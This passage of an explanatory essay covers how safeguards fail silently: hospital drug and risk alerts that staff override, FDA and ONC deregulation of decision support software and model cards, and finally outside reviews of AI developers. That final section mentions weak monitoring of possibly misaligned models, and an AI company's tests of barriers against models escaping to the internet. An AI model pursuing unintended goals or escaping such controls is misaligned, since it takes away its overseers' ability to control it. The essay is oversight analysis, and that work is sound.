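Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. The most common, a reminder to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home, appeared 303,166 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. It often interrupted physicians who had opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. A suicide-risk alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list, not on the reason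 for the current admission.

More than 30 experts reviewed the worst alerts in a single meeting, which took far less effort than investigating each one. They could not remove them all, because about half of the interruptions related to regulations or compliance. The experts didn't recognise the alert about isolation precautions, whose overrides had jumped when universal masking ended. People who proposed a new alert had to report on it within three months of its launch, but it was unclear who was responsible for it after that. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended that every alert have a continuing owner among the clinical staff.

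The review has not yet shown any long-term effect on alert fatigue or patients. It was also poorly suited to finding silent failures, because an alert that stops appearing collects no overrides and so is no longer listed as a problem. A named owner with a fixed review date could help, because the owner would check the alert even if no one had complained.

An alert can fail even under good governance. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an alert that several committees had helped to develop in phases. It appeared 1,866 times in five days, which made the failure hard to overlook. Users dismissed it 91% of the time, and the organisation withdrew it within ten days.

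### What the FDA does not review

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts much decision support software. To qualify, software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decisions, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after release. The training organisation CITI Program lists drug interaction and allergy alerts among the functions that typically qualify as support for a professional's decisions.

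The FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that were not in the law and discouraged useful software. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the exemption's other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define that phrase. The agency also skipped public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

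There is a reasonable case for the change, because when only one treatment makes sense, adding two worse options to satisfy a regulator does not make the software safer. But a doctor may accept a single answer with less thought, and the exemption depends on the doctor's judgement. Australian law also depends on that judgement. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* concludes that the legal risk still falls mainly on the clinician, who has a duty to catch faulty recommendations. Relying on the clinician in this way offers no protection against a silent failure.

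### The end of federal model cards

A second federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies health record software. Certified products support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. In 2023 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule, which required developers of these products to disclose how their predictive tools worked.

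Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025 a tool such as a sepsis alert needed 31 "source attributes", a set of facts often called a model card. They covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, its known limits, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The information had to be available to users in plain language, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

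In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the model cards as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It released the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. The rule removes only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still abolishes the model cards and the duty to manage risks. Most of the changes take effect on December 27, 60 days after publication, and the rest on January 1, 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

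ONC argued that nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the government expects the whole rule to save about $1.5 billion in compliance costs. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the changes. However, Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the cards as some of the only federal transparency requirements for AI in health care.

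ONC has a point about doctors, who are unlikely to read 31 facts about an alert during a shift. The cards were probably more useful to the committees that choose software and set its thresholds. For example, hospitals could have learned from a clear account of the first Epic sepsis model's training data that its definition of sepsis came from billing codes. The requirement was also less than two years old when ONC abolished it, so there had been little time to collect evidence of its benefits.

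However, a model card would not have revealed a silent failure, because it describes a tool as the developer built and tested it, not as it currently runs at one hospital. The section on monitoring might at least have prompted a hospital to ask who was checking that its copy still worked.

### Outside reviews of AI companies

AI companies face the same difficulty. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR thought this was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling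 out misalignment".

METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reviewer with access to private material can therefore discover that a safeguard is weak. But the review assessed the situation in July, so it could not reveal a monitor that stopped working in August. METR also agreed that the risk was low, but it based that judgement mainly on the models' limited abilities, so its agreement does not show that the safeguards worked.

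A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors who only read policies and test reports could approve a filter that has stopped working. They could find the fault by sending test requests through the live system, but a safeguard that failed at a random time would still stay broken for an average of six months before the next audit.

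OpenAI describes more frequent checks in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company had paused its most advanced work after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now prepares safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use, and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. These reviews could reveal a safeguard that is already broken, but not one that breaks after approval.

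OpenAI's strongest models also continually test the barriers that keep models in training off the internet. This resembles running new test patients through a hospital's live system every day. It is the check most likely to expose a silent failure quickly, but it covers only those barriers and only the kinds of escape that the testing models try. OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone must first notice a problem.
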